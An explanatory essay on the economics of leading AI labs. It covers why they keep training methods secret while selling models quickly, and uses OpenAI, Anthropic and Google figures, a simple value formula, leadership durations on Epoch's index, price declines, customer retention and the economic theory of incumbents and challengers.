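# Why leading AI developers make capability jumps in-house and release them quickly

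## Leading labs, capability jumps and the turn away from open publication

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete in the same market. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and do other work. In the 2010s, research groups at such companies published much of what they discovered. The leading developers now do much of the research behind their biggest improvements in-house and disclose little of it, but they often sell the resulting models soon after finishing them.

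Keeping methods secret seems to conflict with selling access to the model. Secrecy is meant to stop rivals from catching up, but any rival can open an account and study the model. Explaining why leading developers do both requires a few terms from the economics of innovation and some history.

### Incumbents, challengers and jumps

An *incumbent*, also called the leader, is a developer that already has one of the strongest models and a large customer base. A *challenger* is a developer that is behind the leader but could overtake it with the next large improvement. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Companies often change places. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, declared an internal "code red". Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Google's models had again fallen behind the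 best American ones.

A *capability jump* is an improvement large enough that a model can do tasks earlier models could not do reliably. The clearest recent example is the arrival of reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which works through a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. OpenAI improved those steps with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on average. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. In competitive programming, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human contestants and o1 in the 89th.

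These figures are OpenAI's own, but outsiders formed a similar view. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* put o1 "head and shoulders above" every other language model on the market, after describing the difficulty of inventing puzzles that o1 could not solve. The jump was uneven, though. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. The model with the headline AIME score of 74% was not yet on sale on launch day, and customers instead got o1-preview, which scored about 45%.

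The leader's *lead* is the time a rival needs to match what the leader has now. Even a forty-point gap on an exam is a short lead if a rival can close it in a month. The length of the lead depends partly on *spillovers*, the benefits that rivals get from research they did not pay for.

In 2022, DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes to find out how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommended increasing both in equal proportion, so that a model with twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) gets twice as much text. DeepMind paid to train the models, but anyone could read the resulting rule for free. A year later, the chip company Cerebras followed the rule in training its own family of open models. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023)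 describes how its researchers even estimated data points from a plot in DeepMind's paper to calculate how much less efficient training would be if they departed from the rule.

*Appropriability* is economists' term for the degree to which a firm captures the returns on its own research. Large spillovers tend to lower it, but a firm whose ideas leak may still earn most of the returns if its rivals lack the chips or customers to exploit those ideas.

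### Methods, weights and access

Arguments about "open" and "closed" AI tend to run together several things that a developer can decide separately.

A lab can publish a method, explaining how it obtained a result. *Open publication*, in the sense that would matter to economists of innovation, means disclosing the work promptly and in enough detail for others to repeat it. A lab can also release a model's weights (its trained parameters), so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. This is usually called *open weights*. Or it can sell access, keeping the weights on its own servers while customers send questions through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program query another).

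*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open-source and closed release a "false dichotomy" for this reason. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems whose components can all be downloaded. She also distinguished access to a model from the components that help others replicate it, such as a technical paper on the training process, the training code and the configuration settings. She noted that developers may withhold these components for competitive reasons, among others.

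A lab can do any of these things without the others. DeepMind's 2022 paper gave a training rule that readers could apply without access to a DeepMind model. It also gave the size of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher (280 billion parameters), which Solaiman classed as fully closed, so outsiders could not use it.

It is also common for developers to release a model's weights but say little about how they built it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30, compared with about 41 for all thirteen companies. Two other open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, so companies that release weights can evidently disclose a lot or a little.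 The index is a rough guide here because it also covers topics such as usage data and economic impact, so a company could explain its algorithms well and still score badly. But training data and training compute, which a rival would want to know about, were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

OpenAI sold access to o1 but kept the weights and detailed method private. Academic researchers could pay to test the model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports results from o1-preview and states that the exact details of how it works are not public. OpenAI told users how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the hidden chain of thought contained, so the researchers could measure how long the model had reasoned about a problem but could not read the reasoning.

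### From the Transformer to GPT-4

Google developed the design behind nearly all of these products and published it openly. Most earlier language systems processed a sentence one position at a time, which made it hard to spread the training of a single example over many processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which instead uses a mechanism called attention to relate every position in a text directly to every other. It set a new record for a single model on a standard English-to-French translation test after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation used to train the best earlier systems.

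"Attention Is All You Need", by Vaswani and colleagues, is about as open as a company's paper could be. It names the datasets and processors, gives the number of training steps, the optimizer settings and the learning rate formula, and ends with a link to the code.

Other firms made products from the Transformer. OpenAI used it to develop the language models that would power ChatGPT, as Hemmadi (2024) recounts in *Publish or profit*, and Aidan Gomez, one of the Transformer paper's eight authors, later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Google also used it, building a Transformer model called BERT into its search engine in 2019. Even so, ChatGPT caught Google by surprise, according to Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

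Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 produced a very large spillover, but how much Google would have earned by keeping it secret is unknown, because nobody knows how long the idea would have stayed secret or how soon someone else would have had it. Attention was already widely used at the time, usually alongside older sequential networks, and the new step was to rely on it alone.

Promising academics that they could keep publishing also helped technology companies recruit them, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Richard Socher, the head of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. It restricted access to its models before it stopped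 describing them. It released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, and offered GPT-3 through an API. Then ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, showed how much money companies could make by selling models.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 four months later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents many results. For instance, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the 10th. But OpenAI said little about how it had made the model. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large systems, it gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method.

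The details OpenAI did disclose were general. It called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model, citing the Google paper, and said it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then refined it with human feedback. One graph shows how accurately OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The horizontal axis measures computing effort as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much computing GPT-4 took.

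Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked the report's two reasons in interviews that week, which the report itself does not do. He told Kahn (2023) that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly (*With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models grew more dangerous (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He also said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's early openness, because open-sourcing very powerful AI would be unwise.

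These remarks are fairly good evidence about motive, because Sutskever put safety second even though it would have been the more flattering explanation. They may be incomplete, since some observers suspected that OpenAI also feared lawsuits over copyrighted training text. Sutskever said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether the data contained pirated material.

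OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4 at launch, offering its text features through ChatGPT and, with a waiting list, through its API. It kept the model's size secret, whereas DeepMind had disclosed Gopher's size without selling access to the model.

Other developers also became less open about their research. Albergotti found that by early 2024 Google was sharing little about how its most advanced models worked, and that Anthropic was publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Google DeepMind later embargoed some strategically sensitive papers for six months (Fortune, 2026).

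Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of that fall may come from a new set of questions and a different group of companies. Comparing the same company across both years is more telling. AI21 Labs, one of the more forthcoming firms, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Large companies still publish many AI papers, but they have become less likely to explain how their most advanced models work.

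### Two linked choices

A leading developer that wants the next capability jump must decide whether to do the research itself or wait for others to publish something it can use. Once it has a result, it must decide whether to release the model or hold it back. Every developer combines its own research with published work to some extent. GPT-4, for example, used Google's published architecture along with work that OpenAI kept to itself. Release is also a matter of degree, and OpenAI sold access to o1-preview before the full o1 was available.

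The decisions depend on each other because rivals learn from products as well as papers. Solaiman notes that outsiders used the GPT-3 API to determine the sizes of the models, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI evidently had this risk in mind with o1. It showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. Even so, within about three months of the release, *o1-Coder* (2024) described an attempt to reproduce the model for programming tasks and mentioned numerous other efforts. The attempt started from what researchers widely believed about OpenAI's method, because they had no full account of it. It doesn't show that anyone had matched o1, but competitors had learned from the release that such a model was possible and roughly which approach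 to try.

A hypothetical example shows why a leading lab might release a model quickly but keep its method secret. Suppose the leader finishes a model today, and its nearest rival would need twelve months to reach the same capability unaided, six months to copy the model once it is on sale, or two months if the leader also published the method. If the leader sells the model now and keeps the method secret, it has the market to itself for six months. If it sells now and publishes the method, it has two months. If it waits eight months to sell, the rival still catches up in month twelve, so the leader gets four months alone after eight months without customer revenue from the model.

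On these assumptions, keeping the method secret makes release more profitable, and waiting loses money because it doesn't stop the rival's own research. But holding the model back could be more profitable if the rival were three years behind, or if the leader could earn more by using the model in its own work than by selling it.

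## What the first lab to reach a capability earns

In the example above, keeping the method secret gave the leader six months alone on the market instead of two. What the four extra months are worth depends on how much the model earns in a month and on how many customers stay once a rival sells something just as good. The lab then has to set all of that against the cost of the research. A short formula puts these together:

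*V* = (*g* × *L*) + *S* − *R*

*V* is what a capability jump is worth to the lab that makes it. *g* is the gross profit per month that the jump adds during the lead. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, which for a language model is nearly all *inference*, the computing used to run the finished model. *L* is the length of the lead in months, counted from the day the lab starts selling the model. *S* is the gross profit the lab keeps making after the lead ends, from customers who could switch to an equal product but don't. *R* is the cost of the research, including salaries, data and failed experiments.

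*g* is easy to overstate because it includes only the gross profit that the release adds. If a lab was making $500 million a month in gross profit before the release and makes $600 million after it, *g* is $100 million. *R* matters when the lab decides whether to start the research, but not when it decides whether to sell the result, because by then the money has been spent. A model that will never earn back its research costs is still worth selling if customers pay more than it costs to run.

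Suppose the research costs $3 billion, the new model adds $400 million a month, and the customers who stay are worth another $1 billion. With a six-month lead, the lab ends up $400 million ahead. With a two-month lead, it loses $1.2 billion, and probably more, since customers have had less time to build anything around the product.

### GPT-5's four months as flagship

Labs don't publish revenue and costs for each model, so outsiders have to work from reports about the whole company. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) does this for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Epoch AI, a research institute that has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, published the study in January 2026. In March, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing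 costs after hearing from people familiar with OpenAI's finances.

The revenue estimate assumes that OpenAI's monthly revenue grew at a steady exponential rate between two reported figures. Monthly revenue first exceeded $1 billion in July 2025 and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. This gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over GPT-5's four months.

For costs, they started from a report that OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies it spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year. They assumed that inference spending rose and fell with revenue, which puts a little over $4 billion of it in GPT-5's period. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion for the period, a margin of roughly 30%.

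Several of the inputs are guesses, so Sevilla and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In 90% of the runs, the gross margin fell between 25% and 45%. They also calculated an operating margin, which subtracts the cost of staff (about $1 billion), sales and marketing ($0.5 billion), and office and legal costs ($0.2 billion). It was about −5%, with a 90% range from −30% to 10%. Neither margin subtracts research costs or the share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, that OpenAI passes to Microsoft under an old investment deal.

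The cost of the research is harder to estimate. The study estimates that OpenAI spent around $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on staff and about $1 billion on data. It attributes to GPT-5 only what OpenAI spent in the four months after 16 April 2025, when it released o3, its previous major reasoning model. That comes to about $5 billion.

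In the formula, *g* is about $0.5 billion a month, *L* is about four months and *R* is about $5 billion, so OpenAI was about $3 billion short of breaking even when GPT-5.2 arrived. To break even, it would have needed ten months at the same rate, or $3 billion from customers who stayed.

The size of that shortfall is uncertain. The $5 billion research estimate could well be too low, because GPT-5 also drew on the earlier research behind o1 and o3. It could also be too high, because it includes everything OpenAI spent on research in those months, some of which will help build later models. The paper presents the comparison as illustrative and gives no interval for it. Including GPT-5.2 doesn't eliminate the shortfall. On the paper's figures, combined gross profit had reached about $4 billion by March 2026 and combined research spending had passed $7 billion, so the gap was still about $3 billion.

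A bigger problem is that the $2 billion of gross profit covers everything OpenAI sold. People were already paying for ChatGPT in July, before GPT-5 came out. If OpenAI had kept bringing in $1 billion a month, it would have made about $4 billion of the $6 billion anyway. GPT-5 would then have added about $2 billion of revenue and, at a 30% margin, about $600 million of gross profit, or around $150 million a month.

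That version is probably too harsh. Without a new model, OpenAI might well have lost subscribers to Google and Anthropic, so GPT-5 may have protected existing revenue as well as adding some. The true *g* depends on what customers would have done that autumn without GPT-5, which nobody has measured. But counting every ChatGPT subscription as GPT-5 revenue gives an upper bound or close to one, and even that amount doesn't cover the cost of the research.

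OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025 and roughly $4 billion on serving free users. Excluding the cost of free users, its gross margin for the year was about 66%, which is normal for a software company. OpenAI presumably serves free users because some will later subscribe or look at advertisements, so the spending on them looks more like an investment in *S* than a cost of earning *g*.

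### "Each model a company"

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei have both argued that each model earns back what it cost to develop. On their account, an AI company loses money only because it is also paying for a much more expensive successor. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length a conversation in which Amodei gave an example to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. A lab spends $100 million developing a model in 2023, then earns $200 million from it in 2024 while spending ten times the first model's development cost on the next one.

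| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year even though each model brings in twice what it cost. This correctly explains how a healthy business can report growing losses, but it compares a model's cost with its revenue without subtracting the inference costs a lab has to pay out of that revenue. Amodei acknowledged inference costs and suggested that they don't change the basic argument.

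If the lab keeps 30% of its revenue after inference costs, as with GPT-5, the first model's $200 million in revenue leaves $60 million, which is less than the $100 million spent on training. At that margin, a lab needs revenue of more than three times the development cost to break even. If revenue is only twice the development cost, the margin has to be at least 50%. Dubach adds that customers must keep paying more for each improvement, and that an open alternative released six months later could shorten the time the lab has to earn that revenue.

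More recent figures from Anthropic look better for Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), its operating loss, which counts both research and running costs, was only $693 million. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

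OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a newsletter article for finance executives, calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the half-year would have been about 55.5% even if half of its research spending had counted as a cost of sales. The unadjusted margin must be higher, so it exceeds the 50% that Amodei's example requires.

So the claim that a model pays for itself looks doubtful for GPT-5 and plausible for Anthropic's models of early 2026. Much of the difference comes from growth. A company whose revenue rises fourteenfold in a year pays for last year's research with this year's much larger sales, which makes almost any research budget look small. It is unclear whether this will last. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which is nearly thirteen years of revenue at the pace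 of early 2026.

### How long first place lasts

AI developers have to earn money from a model quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models it had released within the previous six months, according to its prospectus. OnlyCFO contrasts this with ordinary software, which a company builds and then sells for several years.

Turnover at the top of the rankings is faster than that. Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has worked out which model led at each point since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Including that change, first place changed hands seventeen times by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

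A lab can have longer than seven weeks to earn back $5 billion, because that figure describes individual models, and a lab that replaces its own leading model keeps its lead. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of o1, took first place on 12 September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until the full o1 displaced it and stayed for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months with the jump to reasoning models described in the previous section.

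OpenAI had another long run in 2025. Its o3-pro took the lead on 10 June, GPT-5 followed in August and GPT-5 Pro in October, and Google ended the run after 161 days with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. For the formula, a company's run is usually the better measure of *L*, because OpenAI collects the revenue whichever of its models leads. But OpenAI had to pay for each replacement, so a longer *L* comes with a larger *R*.

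Epoch AI also counts any increase in the index score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5's 61 days in the lead ended when GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 to its 150.0, although the margin of error around each score spans about nine points. Counting only clear differences would make several of the leads last longer.

The model with the highest average score also may not be the best choice for a particular customer. A bank that uses a model to write code won't leave because a rival has improved at chemistry. But a rival can make the lead irrelevant to many customers without reaching first place, by selling a good enough model for less. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the same index by an average of about four months since January 2026.

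Gemini 3 Pro launched 103 days after OpenAI put GPT-5 on sale. At $0.5 billion a month, that is about $1.7 billion in revenue, and revenue from the last three weeks before GPT-5.2 counts under *S*. If OpenAI had waited a month to release GPT-5 and Google had kept to its own schedule, OpenAI would have lost about a third of those 103 days.

### What customers pay once others can match it

When several companies can offer the same capability, they compete on price, and the price tends to fall fast. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the average prices that customers paid on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from different companies. Customers paid about $34 per million tokens for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 39 cents for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, a considerably stronger model. The price of at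 least GPT-4's level of capability therefore fell by a factor of about 86 in two years, or roughly nine each year.

This rate comes from one pair of models and would differ for others. Yeni Şafak reports a broader figure from the research firm Morningstar, whose data show the price of AI text processing falling 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. That drop reflects both the falling price of each capability and customers moving to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure how fast a lead over a particular rival loses its value.

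Labs have also been cutting the prices of strong models. OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July 2026, and in September Anthropic took 20% off Claude Opus, its high-end line. The prospectus warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

Profits can hold up for a while as prices fall, because the cost of running models has been falling too. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue fell by 81% between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO. Part of that drop reflects growth rather than efficiency, because the measure includes research computing, which doesn't rise with every new customer. Cheaper computing helps rivals as much as the leader.

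Some customers stay with a more expensive model even when a cheaper one would be adequate. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent. On OpenRouter, users paid nearly $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, about five times the price of DeepSeek's V3, and used it about twice as much as V3.

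The OpenRouter and Vercel figures support the point that many customers pay several times more for a model they think is better. Once a rival has matched the model, they no longer have that reason to pay more. Aubakirova and colleagues go further and conclude that demand barely responds to price, because across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This is weak evidence for their conclusion. The expensive models are usually better, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from the effect of quality, or show what would happen if Anthropic raised the price of one model while everything else stayed the same.

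### Customers who stay

If first place is brief and prices fall afterwards, what the first lab earns depends heavily on *S*. The best-known argument that *S* can be large comes from the same OpenRouter study. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they started and counted how many returned in each later month. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few did not. Among people who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still using the model in month five. Aubakirova and colleagues report much lower retention for people who joined later.

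The paper calls this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. Developers try each new model on jobs that no earlier model could do. When one works, they build their software around it and then have little reason to switch, even to a slightly better model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never acquired a group of developers who stayed in this way, and the paper infers that neither model was the first to do anything important. It describes the effect as a first-mover advantage that a model can gain only in the short time when users see it as being at the frontier.

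If that is right, a brief lead can earn money for years, and a lab should accept heavy losses to be first. But there are several reasons to doubt that the numbers support this claim.

Many people who try a model in its first weeks already have a difficult task for it and know exactly what they want, while later users include more people who are just trying it out. The early users would probably stay longer even if being first gave the model no advantage. The study can't separate this difference between users from an advantage of being first, because nobody assigned users to join early or late.

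Another problem is that the data end in November 2025, so people who joined in June had only just reached month five. Few of the later groups for these two models can have existed long enough to be compared at the same age.

Neither of the two models with loyal early users led Epoch's index when those users arrived. OpenAI's o3, on sale since April 2025, scored 147.1, against 146.2 for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 143.1 for Claude Opus 4, a larger model than Sonnet 4. The study's most extreme case is GPT-4o mini, whose users from July 2024 stayed while later groups left. OpenAI sold it as a small, cheap model when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index. Users may have stayed with these models because they were the first to do a particular job well, or to do it at an acceptable price. Either would be an advantage, but a lab could gain it without having the most capable model.

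In some groups of DeepSeek users, the share who were active fell and then rose again after two or three months. Aubakirova and colleagues think that the users who returned had tried the alternatives and decided that DeepSeek suited them best. If that reasonable guess is correct, these users left and came back easily, and they stayed because they liked DeepSeek or because it was cheap. A rival with a better offer could presumably win them over again.

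OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because the service attracts people who want to move easily between models. Its figures may therefore understate the loyalty of an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber. They may also understate loyalty because a developer who settles on Claude can open an account with Anthropic directly and will then look like a lost user. But the study counts anyone who sends even one request in a given month as retained, the same as a company that sends a million, so a 40% retention rate isn't enough to calculate what those users were worth.

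Three of the study's five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The firm makes its money by backing young technology companies, and the study recommends that investors treat early loyal users as perhaps the best single sign of a lasting advantage. The retention counts are probably sound, but the interpretation needs more caution because the study's account of lock-in goes well beyond the counts.

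Economists who have studied the same market describe a looser tie between users and models. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which also uses OpenRouter data, found that new models gain users rapidly and then level off within weeks. Some releases mostly took usage from existing models, while others mostly brought new usage. Many applications also used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, adds data from Microsoft's cloud business and reports that newer models often displace the leading ones.

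A company that sends its hard coding problems to Claude and its routine summaries to DeepSeek counts as a retained customer of both. When a better model appears, the company can move a third of its work to that model without closing an account. A lab may therefore keep most of its customers and still lose much of its profit. Usage also levels off within weeks, so a lab learns early whether a release has found a market, but not how long the usage will last. These studies all rely heavily on OpenRouter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered different sets of customers.

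### Switching costs and user data

A customer who stays because the product is still the best is again paying for *g*. *S* is worth something after a rival catches up only if customers have another reason to stay. Economists usually look for *switching costs*, the money and trouble of changing suppliers.

For a developer who reaches a model through an API, some of these switching costs are small. Changing the model can mean changing one name in a program. Testing is the bigger job, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and a company that has spent months adjusting them has to check everything again. Even a small difference in the format of an answer can break software that relies on it. There are few public measurements of these costs. The forum essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* asserts that switching costs are low, and Sevilla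 and colleagues say that deals with businesses are becoming "stickier", but neither offers data.

Many of Anthropic's customers also have no long-term contractual commitment and could cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the decisions of a few customers could change its revenue substantially.

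Anthropic reports in its prospectus a net revenue retention of about 900%, which seems to point the other way. The company takes every customer who paid it in a given quarter, except subscribers to its fixed-price Pro and Max plans, and divides what those customers paid in the same quarter a year later by what they paid originally. At that rate, a group that spent $100 in the first quarter spends about $900 a year later, even after counting the customers who left.

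This is good evidence that existing customers wanted far more of the product, but weak evidence of switching costs. If ten customers were each spending $10 a year ago, and nine have since left while the tenth now spends $900, net revenue retention is 900%. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but we can't tell from the average alone how many customers stayed. Anthropic also released several better models during the year, so the increased spending doesn't show that customers would stay if the models stopped improving.

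The third quarter of 2026 came closer to testing whether customers move freely to whichever model is best. Zvi, who follows the labs closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality over those months. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, though growth slowed to 45% from about 145% in the quarter before. If customers moved freely, one might have expected revenue to fall.

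That isn't clear evidence of loyalty, because the whole market was growing and some of the slowdown may have had nothing to do with rivals. Zvi mentions seasonal demand and customers' objections to the data retention rules on one Anthropic model, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. The quarter is consistent with customers switching gradually, over months rather than days, which would make *S* worth having but not large.

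Much of the revenue that a lab keeps seems to come from customers who stay with the company and move to its newer models. Anthropic's customers from a year ago are spending more now, and models under six months old bring in more than 80% of its revenue, so a good part of that growth must come from existing customers moving to new Anthropic models. A lead can therefore bring in later revenue by giving the lab the first chance to sell those customers its next model. But the lab earns this revenue only if the next model is competitive, and it has to pay for the research again.

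Switching models could become harder. Sevilla and colleagues point to continual learning, in which models keep learning from their work after release. A model that had spent a year learning how a company operates would be hard to replace with a new one, even a more capable one. This is only a possibility for now, so it can't explain the retention measured so far.

The other common argument for a lasting advantage is a feedback loop in which more users give a lab more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Search engines and recommendation systems have worked somewhat like this. The idea is plausible for language models too, because a lab can see which answers people accept and where they give up.

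There is less evidence for this loop than for switching costs. The labs don't publish how much their users' data improve their models, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect is large. User data alone don't seem to be enough. OpenAI has the world's most popular chatbot, but it still spent about $1 billion on data in 2025, including payments for human experts and for practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

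The data may not even reach the lab that built the model. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* gives the example of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from the leading labs and also competes with those labs. The labs earn a fee for each request, but Cursor can see which of a model's suggested changes programmers keep, and it trains its own models on that information.

A very large user base hasn't kept a lab in front either. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in December 2025, a few weeks after Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index from OpenAI. Google also has a huge number of users, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from user data. But Anthropic, whose chatbot has far fewer users, has also led the index more than once.

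## Whether the leader or a challenger gains more from the next jump

The formula counts only the profit that a new model adds, so the same model is worth less to a lab that already has many customers. A leader whose profit rises from $500 million to $600 million a month gains only $100 million a month, while a challenger that starts from zero and earns as much from the model gains the full $600 million. By this measure, the challenger has much more reason to pay for the research. But the leader could also lose up to $500 million a month if the challenger develops the model first.

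Economists have argued for decades about which of these matters more. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) traces the argument to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1942 that innovation depends on the temporary monopolies it creates. The later papers reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about the leader's rivals.

### What a leader gains when no rival is close

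An example with invented numbers makes the papers easier to compare. A leader earns 10 a year from its current model, and a challenger earns nothing. The leader would earn 16 a year with a better model. If the challenger gets that model instead, the challenger earns 8 and the leader's profit falls to 4.

With no rival in sight, the leader would earn 16 from the new model but lose the 10 it already earns, for a gain of only 6. An outsider would earn 8 from the model and lose nothing, so it has more reason to develop it.

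Kenneth Arrow made this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses a cost-cutting invention to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is *P* before the invention and *P′* after it, the monopolist gains *P′* − *P*. When the invention cuts costs far enough, the outsider can collect all of *P′* in royalties. Arrow showed that the monopolist also gains less from small inventions. A monopolist keeps prices high and sells less than a competitive industry would, so the same saving per unit produces a smaller total saving. Economists now call the loss of existing profit the *replacement effect*, a name that Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits to Jean Tirole.

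Arrow's monopolist has no rivals who can invent anything, so his argument doesn't imply that the leading AI lab will stop innovating. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can attack with their own innovations, is "more nearly competitive than monopolistic", and every AI lab that has held first place has been in that position.

Arrow's proof also concerns a cheaper way of making the same thing, whereas a capability jump is closer to a new product. A firm with two products can sell each to the customers who value it most. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than an outsider would, if the new product is better than the old one. OpenAI was in roughly this position with o1. Its raters preferred o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics but not for some ordinary writing, so GPT-4o was still useful. If the leader in the example could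 earn another 3 by keeping the old model on sale as a cheap option, it would gain 9 instead of 6, more than the outsider's 8.

### What a leader loses if a rival gets there first

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed a leader under threat. In their model, which Gilbert explains in his survey, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent on a new technology, and whichever firm spends more on research gets it. The monopolist can no longer count on keeping its 10. It earns 16 if it wins and 4 if it loses, so winning is worth 12. The newcomer will spend at most 8, so the monopolist can outspend it.

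| Situation | Leader's profit with the new model | Leader's profit without it | Leader's gain | Challenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival in sight | 16 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Challenger about to succeed | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Spending on research to stop a rival from making the jump first is called *pre-emption*. The leader can have reason to do this without being sure that the rival will succeed. If the challenger's chance of success is *p*, the leader gains 6 + 6*p*, which is more than 8 when *p* is above one in three.

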